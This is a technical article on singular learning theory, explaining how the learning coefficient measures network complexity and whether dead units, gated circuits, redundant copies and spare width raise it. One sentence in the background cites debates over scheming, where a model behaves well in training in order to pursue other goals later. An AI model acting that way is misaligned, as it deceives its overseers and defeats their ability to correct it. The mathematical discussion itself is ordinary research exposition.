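# The complexity cost of unused and redundant circuits in neural networks, according to singular learning theory

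## Background: how the learning coefficient measures a network's complexity

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed since around 2000. It studies models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, and neural networks are the best-known example. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how complex a trained network is. λ can be far lower than the parameter count would suggest, because many parameters can vary without making the network perform worse.

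The theory bears on whether training disfavours "idle machinery", meaning any part of a network that one could remove without changing its outputs on the training data. Examples include neurons that never fire, spare copies of a circuit (a group of weights that together do some job), and circuits whose results nothing downstream uses. This question matters to people who reverse-engineer networks because the answer affects how much idle machinery they should expect to find. It also matters to people who argue over whether training disfavours scheming, where a model behaves well in training as a strategy for pursuing other goals later.

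It is tempting to answer by counting weights: more machinery takes more weights, so it must be more complex. Singular learning theory counts differently.

### Parameters, functions and loss

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights on the connections between neurons. Each setting of the parameters gives one function from inputs to outputs. The loss measures how poorly that function fits the data. It is the average, over all examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. Squared error is equivalent, up to constants, if the outputs have Gaussian noise. Training searches for parameters with low loss.

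Neural networks often have degeneracy, meaning that many parameter settings give the same function, or at least the same loss. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling every weight into it and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, from transformers. Part of each attention head multiplies two weight matrices together, and only their product affects the output, so any other pair with the same product would work equally well.

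Degeneracy differs from one solution to another, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, so one cannot account for it by subtracting a fixed number of surplus parameters. Suppose a tiny network outputs w₁w₂x for an input x, and the correct output is always zero. The network is perfect whenever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, so the perfect settings form a cross. At most points on the cross, only one of the parameters can change without affecting the output. At the centre either can, but changing both at once breaks the solution. Classical statistics assumes that every change of parameters changes the model. Models that satisfy this assumption are called "regular", and those that violate it, including neural networks, are called "singular".

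### Volume and the learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where the loss lies within ε of its minimum. A large V(ε) means that a great many settings are nearly as good as the best one, so it takes little information to specify one of them. As ε shrinks, the region shrinks too, and the learning coefficient is the exponent that governs how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ as ε goes to zero, for some constant c.

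Halving the tolerated error ε therefore multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying the parameters takes λ more bits of precision.

Three losses with a single parameter w show how this works.

- If the loss is w², the settings within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is w⁴, they run from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. With ε = 0.0001 that interval is ten times as wide as the one for w².
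- If the loss is flat, every setting is as good as every other. V(ε) does not depend on ε at all, so λ = 0.

A parameter that affects the loss quadratically adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, and a free parameter, which can vary without changing the loss, adds nothing. If all d parameters affect the loss quadratically, λ = d/2, as in every regular model. In Murfet's example, there are ten variables but the loss is a sum of only eight squares, so λ = 8/2 = 4. In general, if N_free of a network's N parameters are free and the rest contribute quadratic terms, λ = (N − N_free)/2. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) obtains a similar formula for networks with polynomial activations. At well-behaved points of these networks, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries.

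Counting free parameters does not always suffice. The loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so a count based on curvature would treat w as free, yet it costs 1/4. The cross from the w₁w₂x network is another awkward case. Its loss is w₁²w₂² (for inputs whose average square is 1), and within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 the volume works out as

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

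The exponent is 1/2, as it would be if only one parameter mattered, but the volume also has a logarithmic factor. In the full volume law, this factor is (−log ε)^(m−1), where the whole number m is the multiplicity. Here m = 2, and in the simpler cases m = 1. A larger m means slightly more volume at the same λ. Even in small networks, λ can be far below the regular value. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, analyses a three-parameter network with λ = 3/4, half the regular value of 3/2.

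The learning coefficient λ depends on the data as well as the weights, since the data determine the loss, so the same network can have a different λ on different inputs. It measures how precisely a particular architecture's weights must be set to implement a function, which need not match our intuitive sense of simplicity. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) give a contrived example, a model that blends a simple function f₁ and a random lookup table f₂ as w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂. The simple function has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table has λ = 1/16, because near w = 0 the eighth power makes the model almost insensitive to w. They suspect that real networks behave less strangely than this, but they do not claim to have shown it.

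### Free energy: how complexity trades against loss

λ matters for learning because of what it does to Bayesian probabilities. A Bayesian learner starts with some probability spread over all parameter settings and reweights them as data arrive. After n data points, a setting with loss L has its weight multiplied by e^(−nL). To find out how strongly the learner favours a whole region of settings, add up the weights across it. The usual way to report the result is the free energy, minus the logarithm of that total, so that a low free energy means a strongly favoured region.

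One can nearly read the formula off the definition of V. Suppose the lowest loss in the region is L. A setting whose loss exceeds L by much less than 1/n keeps almost its full weight relative to the best setting, while one that exceeds L by much more than 1/n has lost almost everything. The total is therefore about e^(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

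free energy ≈ nL + λ log n.

Watanabe proved the exact version, which also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and leaves a remainder that does not grow with n. His proof needs a condition on the loss, which holds automatically if some setting of the network reproduces the true data-generating process. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

The Bayesian information criterion, nL + (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters, has a penalty of (d/2) log n in place of λ log n. The two penalties are equal when λ = d/2 but can otherwise differ greatly. For a model with 1,000 parameters and a million data points, the classical penalty is about 6,900; if λ is 100, the true penalty is about 1,380. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression as a description length, in which λ log n is, to leading order,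 the length of the message needed to transmit the model's parameters to a precision that n data points can justify.

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so the learner's preferences can change as data accumulate. Say that solution A has loss 0.21 and λ = 10, while solution B fits slightly better, with loss 0.20, but has λ = 20. Using natural logarithms:

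| Data points n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 279 | 338 | A |
| 10,000 | 2,192 | 2,184 | B, barely |
| 100,000 | 21,115 | 20,230 | B |

The crossover comes at about 9,100 data points. Before that, the cruder solution has the lower free energy because many more settings implement it. Afterwards, the accumulated evidence for B outweighs the difference in volume. The middle row is close enough that the terms left out of the formula could reverse the result. The outer rows are not close, since free energies are logarithms and a gap of 59 means odds of e^59 to one.

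If the two solutions have the same loss, the nL terms cancel and there is no crossover. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives the log odds between them as the difference in λ times log n, up to smaller terms. A difference of 1/2, the contribution of one quadratic parameter, makes the solution with lower λ about a thousand times more probable after a million data points. Idle parts fall under this case because removing them changes no outputs on the training data, so the loss stays the same. Whether a Bayesian learner disfavors them therefore depends on whether they raise λ, not on how many weights they occupy.

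Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which changes a single setting of the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, rather than by Bayesian reweighting. The idea that gradient descent ends up where the Bayesian learner would put its probability is, in Wang and Murfet's words, "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

### The local learning coefficient and how to estimate it

λ as Watanabe first defined it describes a whole parameter space, and the most degenerate of the best solutions sets its value. A trained network sits at one solution, quite possibly a different one. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, which Lau and colleagues introduced, is the same exponent with the volume restricted to a small ball around the trained parameters, in which no other setting has lower loss. The table above compares solutions by their local values in just this sense.

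Exact values of the learning coefficient are difficult to obtain. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites exact results for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers, and for a related kind of linear regression, but it derives only an upper bound for three-layer networks in general.

For larger models, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, the procedure takes many small, noisy steps down the loss gradient, with a pull back towards the starting point, and records the loss along the way. The estimate is the average rise in loss above the starting value, multiplied by n/log n, so a network whose loss barely rises when its weights move has a low estimated LLC. For the one-parameter losses w² and w⁴, the ideal version of this procedure gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

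The reliability of the estimates depends on the network. On deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues found that the estimates closely matched the known values. They did not prove that the pull towards the starting point leaves the coefficient unchanged, but they conjecture that it does, and their experiments support this. Nobody knows the true value for an ordinary image classifier, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks in similar conditions. Urdshals and colleagues provide an independent check at larger scale, using Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLC were harder to compress, and for quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) the relationship was linear over a large part of training. This is good evidence that the estimates track something real about how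 much of a network its behaviour depends on, but it does not show whether their absolute values are accurate.

### Behavioural loss

The training loss is a slightly awkward basis for studying a network's internal parts. Two parameter settings can have equal loss but compute different functions, if one does better on some examples and worse on others, and the volume V(ε) does not distinguish between them. A network that has not finished training may also not be at a minimum, in which case the LLC is not properly defined.

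Bushnaq and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring with a different loss from the one used in training. This behavioural loss is the average squared difference, over the training inputs, between the outputs of a network with altered weights and those of the original trained network. The original weights have zero loss, so they are always at a minimum, and any other weights with zero loss give the same outputs on every training input. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) similarly measures volume by how much a network's output probabilities differ from the original ones.

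Bushnaq and colleagues say that λ for the behavioural loss is at least as high as λ for the training loss, because keeping every output fixed is a stricter condition than keeping the average loss fixed. For example, suppose a network's output is a point on a circle, (cos w, sin w), and its target is the centre. Every w gives the same training loss, so λ = 0. But the output changes with w, so the behavioural loss relative to w = 0 is close to w² for small w, and its λ is 1/2.

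The claim needs a condition that they do not state. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the rule that if one loss never exceeds a constant multiple of another, the first loss has a λ no higher than the second's. So the claim holds if, near the trained weights, the rise in training loss is at most a constant multiple of the behavioural loss. Every setting with small behavioural loss then also has a small rise in training loss. The condition can fail for a network that fits its data badly. For example, suppose the output is w² and the target is −1. The best setting is w = 0. Near it, the training loss (w² + 1)² rises like 2w², which gives λ = 1/2, while the behavioural loss is w⁴, which gives λ = 1/4. The condition holds when a network trained on squared error hits its targets exactly, because the two losses are then the same function.

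### The loss scale

λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, which corresponds to infinite data. With n data points, only loss differences of about 1/n or more matter much to a Bayesian learner, so the relevant exponent is the one at ε ≈ 1/n. The loss scale is ε, the size of loss difference treated as negligible. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define λ(ε) at each loss scale as the slope of log V(ε) against log ε.

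The paper's example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c small. At large ε the quartic term dominates and λ(ε) is close to 1/4. At small ε the quadratic term dominates and λ(ε) rises to 1/2. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c, so the change happens around ε = c⁴ (the paper prints c^(1/4), which looks like a mistake). With c = 0.1, that is a loss scale of 0.0001, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 data points. The same weight therefore adds less complexity for a learner with a thousand examples than for one with a million, where it adds the full 1/2.

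So a part of a network can add some complexity, but too little to matter in practice. *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it*, a LessWrong post, goes further and argues that the degeneracy in realistic learning is much stronger than exact singularities alone would imply. For a Bayesian learner, the amount of data sets the scale ε. There is no such rule for a network trained by gradient descent, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of scale an open problem. They suggest choosing ε to suit the question being studied, for instance by setting it near the variation between copies of a network trained from different random starting points.

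## When the costs of separate parts add up and when they do not

Whether an idle part raises λ depends on how the loss responds when its weights change together with the rest of the network's weights. Split the weights into two groups, w₁ and w₂, and let K be the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Let λ₁ and m₁ be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of the first group on its own, and λ₂ and m₂ those of the second. Depending on the form of K, the λ of the whole network can be the sum of λ₁ and λ₂, one of them alone, or something in between.

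### The sum rule

Suppose that K = K₁(w₁) + K₂(w₂), so that each group makes its own contribution to the loss. A Bayesian learner with n data points multiplies the weight of each setting by e^(−nK), which here splits into e^(−nK₁) times e^(−nK₂). The total over all settings therefore splits as well:

Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK) dw₁ dw₂ = Z₁(n) · Z₂(n).

By the volume law, Z₁(n) shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ₁) (log n)^(m₁−1), and Z₂(n) does the same with λ₂ and m₂. Multiplying the two gives

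Z(n) ∝ n^(−(λ₁+λ₂)) (log n)^(m₁+m₂−2).

The power of log n is always one less than the multiplicity, so

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1.

Lin (2010) proves the rule by this argument in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. Aoyagi (2025) extends it to any number of groups in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Adding two copies of the cross-shaped loss with separate weights gives w₁²w₂² + w₃²w₄², which has λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and m = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

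The free energy is minus the logarithm of Z, so free energies add too. If the prior treats the two groups independently, they add exactly at every n. Other priors give the same λ as long as they are smooth and positive near the solution, because their density there lies between two positive constants, and constant factors do not change an exponent.

The rule relies on the two contributions never cancelling each other. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, and they have studied its complex counterpart for longer. *Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* (2008) gives the complex threshold of f(x) + g(y) as the smaller of 1 and the sum of the two thresholds. The cap of 1 exists because f and g can cancel. Real functions that take both signs can also cancel. For instance, x² + y² − z² is zero along a whole cone, and the volume where it lies within ε of zero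 is proportional to ε, so its exponent is 1 instead of the sum, 3/2. An excess loss is never negative, so its parts cannot cancel and the cap does not apply.

### The free rule

If K does not depend on w₂, then Z₂(n) is the same for every n, and λ = λ₁ however many weights w₂ contains. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) works out a simple case in which the loss is the squared distance from a flat subspace defined by c independent equations. In that case λ = c/2, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space.

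Often, though, a group of weights is free only while the other weights keep their trained values. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) quotes a bound that Watanabe proved for this case. Suppose w₁ contains d₁ weights, and K stays at zero for every nearby w₂ while the weights in w₁ keep their trained values. Then λ ≤ d₁/2.

The bound follows from the comparison rule. If one loss never exceeds a constant multiple of another, its λ is no higher than the other's. When w₁ is at its trained values, K is at its minimum, so its slope is zero. Moving w₁ a small distance r therefore raises K by at most Cr², with the same constant C for every nearby w₂. The loss r² is a sum of d₁ squares, so its λ is d₁/2, and the λ of K is at most that.

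λ falls below the bound when K rises more slowly than r². In Kurumadani's example, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. In truth both coins are fair. The model has three parameters: the bias of each coin and the odds of picking the first one. When both coins are fair, the odds have no effect, so that parameter is free and the bound gives λ ≤ 2/2 = 1. But suppose that one coin leans towards heads and the other towards tails by the same amount. The average number of heads does not change, and the excess loss grows only as the fourth power of the bias. In suitable coordinates and with even odds, K is θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴ plus smaller terms. Changing the odds slightly alters the coefficients but does not bring them to zero. So λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 0 = 3/4, which is the value that Kurumadani obtains by a full calculation.

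Counting free weights this way gives an upper bound on λ, but the bound can be loose. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* mentions that an earlier upper bound for three-layer networks is in some cases far from the known values.

### The product rule

Now suppose that K = K₁(w₁) · K₂(w₂). The loss is zero whenever either factor is zero, and the integral of e^(−nK) no longer splits. A different integral does:

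I(z) = ∫ K^(−z) dw₁ dw₂ = I₁(z) · I₂(z).

Near a perfect setting, K is close to zero and K^(−z) is very large, so the integral is finite only if z is small enough. By the volume law, V(ε) grows like ε^λ, so the settings with loss between ε and ε + dε have volume proportional to ε^(λ−1) dε, and the integral behaves like ∫ ε^(λ−1−z) dε near zero. This is finite exactly when z < λ, so λ is the smallest z at which the integral is infinite.

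The product I₁(z) · I₂(z) becomes infinite as soon as one of its factors does. Hence

λ = the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂.

Lin proves this along with the rule for the multiplicity m. If λ₁ and λ₂ differ, m is the multiplicity of the group with the smaller λ. If they are equal, both factors become infinite at the same z, so m = m₁ + m₂.

This rule can make λ very small even for a large group of weights. If K₁ is the sum of the squares of a thousand weights, then λ₁ = 500, but multiplying K₁ by the square of one more weight reduces λ to 1/2. Losses of roughly this form arise when a single weight controls whether a circuit's result reaches the output, so the product rule matters for switched-off circuits.

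### Free directions that interact

The cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂² is the simplest product. Each factor has λ = 1/2, so the product rule gives λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2, which matches the direct volume calculation.

At the centre of the cross, either weight can move without changing the loss, but only while the other stays at 0. If w₁ moves to 0.5, the loss becomes 0.25w₂², so w₂ is now an ordinary quadratic weight and adds 1/2 to λ. Counting both weights as free would miss this and give λ = 0.

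The extra freedom at the centre is worth something, but not much. Compare the cross with a loss of w₂² alone, where w₁ is free and w₂ is not. With a million data points, making w₂ free as well would multiply the total Bayesian weight by about √n = 1,000. The cross multiplies it by only about log n ≈ 14. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

Bushnaq and colleagues use this loss to define interacting free directions. A free direction is a way of changing the parameters that keeps the behavioural loss at zero. Free directions interact if moving along one affects whether the others remain free. Their example of free directions that do not interact is a network with three weights and loss w₁². When w₁ is zero, w₂ and w₃ can both take any value, so the perfect settings fill a plane. When free directions interact, the perfect settings do not fill the space those directions span. The formula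 λ = (N − N_free)/2 is therefore reliable only if the N_free directions do not interact.

Bushnaq and colleagues add that two free directions can also reduce the effective number of weights by a fractional amount between 1 and 2. For example, the product rule gives λ = 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴, whose factors have λ = 1/2 and 1/4. That is half the λ of one quadratic weight, so the network's two weights count as half a weight, and its two free directions together reduce the count by 1.5.

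### When two parts of a network are independent

The sum rule applies to a real network when the loss splits into a sum, with one term for each part. For this to happen, the two parts must at least share no weights, and neither may feed its results into the other. Parts in series break the second condition. For example, suppose the output is w₁w₂x, with both weights trained to 1 and inputs whose average square is 1. The behavioural loss is then (w₁w₂ − 1)². Changing either weight alone raises the loss quadratically, so each has λ = 1/2 by itself. But raising w₁ and lowering w₂ so that their product stays at 1 leaves the loss unchanged, and the λ of the pair is 1/2, not 1.

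The easiest case is a network whose parts write to separate output coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a network that outputs the list (M₁, M₂), where M₁ and M₂ are modules (groups of weights that interact mainly with each other). The squared distance between two output vectors is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The behavioural loss is therefore exactly L₁(w₁) + L₂(w₂), and the sum rule applies. They also give each module its own inputs, but the loss would split the same way if the modules shared inputs.

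Graziani notes that the same reasoning applies beyond squared error to any loss with a positive definite Hessian in the outputs, meaning that every small change in the outputs raises the loss quadratically.

Classifiers and language models produce a score for each possible answer and use the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities, so scores do not satisfy Graziani's condition. Aoyagi shows that λ depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose that one module in a two-class classifier sets the first score and another module sets the second. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so the modules share one output even though they appear to have separate ones.

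### Two parts that share an output

Sharing an output is the usual situation. In a transformer, for instance, every attention head adds its result to the same running total. So suppose that the network computes M₁(w₁, x) + M₂(w₂, x). Changing the weights changes the first part's result by e₁(x) and the second part's by e₂(x), and the behavioural loss is the average of (e₁ + e₂)² over the training inputs. Write A₁ and A₂ for the averages of e₁² and e₂². These are the losses that each part would have on its own. Then

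K = A₁ + A₂ + 2 · average(e₁e₂).

The last term involves both groups of weights, so we cannot apply the sum rule directly. We can still show that the term is harmless if the errors are not too closely aligned. Let ρ be the average of e₁e₂ divided by √(A₁A₂). This is the correlation between the two errors, without the usual subtraction of their means, and it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that for all weights near the trained ones, ρ stays between −r and r for some fixed r below 1. Since 2√(A₁A₂) is never more than A₁ + A₂, the cross term is at most r(A₁ + A₂) in size, and

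(1 − r)(A₁ + A₂) ≤ K ≤ (1 + r)(A₁ + A₂).

K therefore lies between two positive multiples of A₁ + A₂. Applying the comparison rule in both directions shows that K has the same λ as A₁ + A₂, which is λ₁ + λ₂. The multiplicities also combine as before.

The costs still add up when the parts' errors are strongly correlated. Take the output w₁x + w₂x², with both weights trained to zero and x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The loss is w₁²/3 + w₁w₂/2 + w₂²/5, and the correlation between the errors from the two terms is 0.97 or −0.97, depending on the signs of the weights. The cross term makes the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum four times as large at every ε, so the exponent of ε stays at λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

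Aoyagi proves a more general version of this. If a network's error is a polynomial in x whose coefficients depend on the weights, and the inputs fill a region rather than just a few points, then the average squared error lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients. So if the errors of two parts share no powers of x, the parts' costs add up.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, the costs of the parts do not add up. If we train the same network only on x = 0 and x = 1, then x² = x on those inputs and the output is (w₁ + w₂)x. Lowering w₂ can undo any increase in w₁, so λ is now 1/2. The architecture and weights are the same as before, but the two parts are no longer independent on this data. The same is true of two copies of one circuit and of some backup circuits.

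In Aoyagi's result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, complexity costs add up across groups of neurons but not always within a group. The proof splits the inputs into regions according to which neurons fire. The network's λ is a sum over groups of neurons, and each group contributes the λ of a linear network of the same size. Consider a neuron with one input weight, one bias and one output weight. These three parameters can be rescaled without changing the neuron's output, and Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 1. Two such neurons that fire on different sets of training inputs form two groups, so their combined λ is 2. If they fire on exactly the same training inputs, and continue to do so under small changes of their weights, they act as a single linear unit and their combined λ is 1.

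When two parts share an output, their combined λ can be smaller than λ₁ + λ₂ but not larger, by the comparison rule, because (e₁ + e₂)² is never more than 2e₁² + 2e₂². This holds whatever the correlation between the errors. λ can be smaller than the sum only if the correlation gets close to −1, because only then do the errors cancel. But if an error can change sign when the weights change, a correlation of 1 at one setting of the weights becomes −1 at another.

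In a trained network, the errors of two similar parts may be almost perfectly correlated. Whether their complexity costs add up then depends on how small a difference in loss the learner can detect. Suppose the output is w₁f(x) + w₂g(x), where f and g each have an average square of 1 and their correlation is −0.9999. Raising both weights by t raises the loss by 0.0002t². A learner with 1,000 data points cannot detect loss differences much below 0.001, so it cannot detect this change for any t up to 1, and the pair's complexity cost is about 1/2. A learner with a million data points can detect differences of about 0.000001. Moving either weight far by itself, or both together, then raises the loss noticeably, and the cost is close to 1.

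### The weights between the parts

The sum so far covers only the weights inside the two parts. A fully connected layer also has weights that run from one part to the other, and these must stay at zero to keep the parts separate. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the parameters into three sets: those inside M₁, those inside M₂, and those that connect them. Their behavioural loss has a third term, which is zero as long as the connecting weights are zero. They conclude that the parts' degrees of freedom add up if one considers only settings where the connecting weights stay at zero. A Bayesian learner, however, spreads its probability over all settings, including those where these weights are not zero.

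A network with two inputs and two outputs shows how much this can matter. Let

y₁ = a·x₁ + d·x₂ and y₂ = c·x₁ + b·x₂.

The first module is the weight a, the second is b, and training has left the connecting weights c and d at zero. In the formulas below, each letter stands for the change in that weight since training. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, each with an average square of 1, the behavioural loss is a² + b² + c² + d², so λ = 2. The modules contribute 1 and the two connecting weights contribute the other 1. Holding a weight at zero adds as much to λ here as holding it at any other value. But if x₁ = x₂ on every training input, the loss is (a + d)² + (b + c)² and λ = 1, so the connecting weights add nothing to the modules' contribution.

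C connecting weights can add at most C/2 to λ. Near the trained solution, moving them by a small distance changes the output by at most a constant times that distance. So K is at most a constant times the sum of two terms, the loss with the connecting weights set to zero and the sum of the squares of those weights. The comparison and sum rules then give λ ≤ λ₁ + λ₂ + C/2. This bound can be large. If a layer of 100 neurons feeds another layer of 100, and each layer is split evenly between two modules, 5,000 of the 10,000 weights are connecting weights, and they could add as much as 2,500 to λ.

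Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how large this term is in practice. They note that there may be more free directions that involve moving the connecting weights, and that these may interact with the free directions inside each module. This uncertainty weakens any argument that training favours modular networks because their free directions do not interact. The term disappears if the architecture has no connecting weights, as when two separate networks run side by side and only their outputs are added.

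## The cost of dead units, switched-off circuits and spare width

A weight held at zero counts towards λ like any other, so the amount an idle part adds to λ depends on how many weights must stay fixed to keep it idle. That number can be zero, one or several thousand, and it may have little to do with how many weights the part contains.

### Dead units

Suppose a ReLU unit's weighted sum, including its bias, is well below zero on every training input. The unit then outputs zero on all of them, and still does after any small change to its incoming weights or bias. Its outgoing weights only multiply zero, so they can take any value. Near the trained solution, the loss doesn't depend on any of the unit's parameters, so by the free rule the unit adds 0 to λ.

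Aoyagi gives the example of a network with two non-negative inputs and two ReLU units, which compute x₁ + x₂ − 2 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1. The second sum never exceeds −1, so the second unit never fires. Aoyagi deletes it before calculating λ, which removes four of the network's eight parameters: two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight. The other unit also has four parameters, but scaling its incoming weights and bias up and its outgoing weight down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. This leaves three directions that affect the output, so λ is 3/2 with or without the dead unit.

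A dead unit's incoming weights are free only within a region, because a large enough change would make the unit fire. This limit adds an amount to the free energy that does not grow with the data. If a unit stays silent in a quarter of the settings that the prior covers, requiring silence divides the volume by four at every ε, which adds log 4, or about 1.4 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) A thousand such units add 1,400 nats. A thousand separate quadratic weights that must stay at zero add 6,900 nats after a million data points, and more as the data grows.

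Some networks have no region of weight space where a unit is dead. If the units have no biases and the inputs surround the origin, every weighted sum is positive on some inputs unless all the incoming weights are exactly zero. Units with smooth activation functions also have no exactly dead state, but they can come close to one. The swish function, x/(1 + e^(−x)), outputs about −0.00000004 at x = −20. Changing an outgoing weight by 1 there changes the behavioural loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to detect with a trillion data points. Such a unit adds complexity in the limit of infinite data but not at any realistic loss scale.

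### Circuits behind gate weights

Suppose a circuit with weights w computes a result h(w, x) on input x. The network multiplies this result by a weight g before it reaches the output, and g is zero after training. Let H(w) be the average of h(w, x)² over the training inputs. The behavioural loss is the product g²H(w), so λ is the smaller of 1/2 (from g²) and the λ of H. If the trained circuit's result is not zero, H stays positive for all nearby w, so the loss there is zero only when g is zero. The local λ is then 1/2, however many weights the circuit has.

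A direct calculation gives the same answer and a little more. The Bayesian learner's total weight is the sum of e^(−ng²H(w)) over all g and w. Summing over g first gives √(π/(nH(w))), so

Z(n) ∝ n^(−1/2) · ∫ H(w)^(−1/2) dw.

Only the first factor depends on the number of data points, n, so the circuit's complexity cost is ½ log n plus a constant, as long as the integral is finite. The ½ log n term is about 7 nats for a million data points and 14 for a trillion. λ is the same whether the gate controls ten weights or ten million.

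The integral also weights each setting w of the circuit's contents by 1/√H(w), which is one over the typical size of the circuit's result. A circuit whose result is ten times as large has a log weight lower by log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Apart from this effect of size, the data don't favor one computation over another.

The 14 nats account only for disconnecting some weights, not for those weights containing a particular algorithm. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 weights does a certain job only when each weight lies in a particular tenth of its range. Then only a fraction 10^(−1000) of the settings behind the gate contain that circuit, which amounts to 2,300 nats at every n. The data neither penalise an elaborate circuit behind a closed gate nor favour its formation or survival.

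A single gate weight is also a favourable case. If the circuit sends its result to k outputs, each with its own gate weight, the loss is (g₁² + … + g_k²)H(w), and λ is the smaller of k/2 and the λ of H. A neuron in a transformer typically writes to every coordinate of the network's running total. With 4,096 coordinates, closing all the gates adds 2,048 to λ, or about 57,000 nats at n = 10¹².

Making the circuit's own result vanish may silence the circuit with a smaller λ, which is the λ of H. If the whole signal passes through a single weight somewhere earlier, setting that weight to zero gives a λ of 1/2, however many outgoing weights come after it. If the signal passes through a ReLU unit that can die, H is zero throughout a region of w, so its λ is 0 and silencing the circuit adds no complexity. The settings with a dead circuit then outweigh those with a live circuit behind a closed gate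 by a factor that grows at least as fast as √n.

Putting two gate weights in series makes the loss g₁²g₂²H(w). λ is still 1/2, but the multiplicity rises to 2 because closing either gate switches off the circuit. This lowers the free energy by log log n, so at n = 10¹² the complexity penalty falls from about 14 nats to about 10.5.

### Spare width in a linear network

A spare unit in a fully connected layer has many gate weights on both sides, since setting either all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights to zero silences it. The effect on λ is clearest in linear networks, where mathematicians know λ exactly.

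Take a network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, with no nonlinearity and no biases. It computes y = BAx, where A holds the incoming weights and B the outgoing ones. Suppose that the true map from inputs to outputs has rank r, meaning that r hidden units are enough to carry it. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its learning coefficients in 2005, as *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) records. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, set out the formula. In the main case,

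λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8.

If M + N + H + r is odd, λ is 1/8 higher and the multiplicity is 2 instead of 1. The main case holds when M + r ≤ N + H, N + r ≤ M + H and H + r ≤ M + N. If H + r > M + N, λ = MN/2.

With ten inputs, ten outputs and a true rank of 2, the formula gives these values.

| Hidden width H | Number of weights | Half the number of weights | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 18 |
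| 3 | 60 | 30 | 22 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 42 |
| 18 | 360 | 180 | 50 |

At width 2 the network has no spare units, but λ is still below 20 because any invertible 2 × 2 matrix can mix the two hidden units, as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing. The weights can therefore move in four directions without changing the network's output, so λ = (40 − 4)/2 = 18.

The first spare unit adds 4, and the product rule explains why. Choose coordinates in which the true map uses only the first two inputs and the first two outputs. The network's overall map is a 10 × 10 table of numbers. The two working units can adjust the 36 entries in the first two rows and columns, so they can cancel anything that the spare unit does there. What remains, after a suitable change of coordinates, is an 8 × 8 block that links the unused inputs to the unused outputs. If the spare unit has incoming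 weights a₁, …, a₈ and outgoing weights b₁, …, b₈ for these, it contributes b_i·a_j to each entry. The sum of the squares is

(a₁² + … + a₈²)(b₁² + … + b₈²).

Each factor has λ = 8/2 = 4, so the product has λ = 4 with multiplicity 2. The total is 18 + 4 = 22, and the multiplicity matches the one in the formula.

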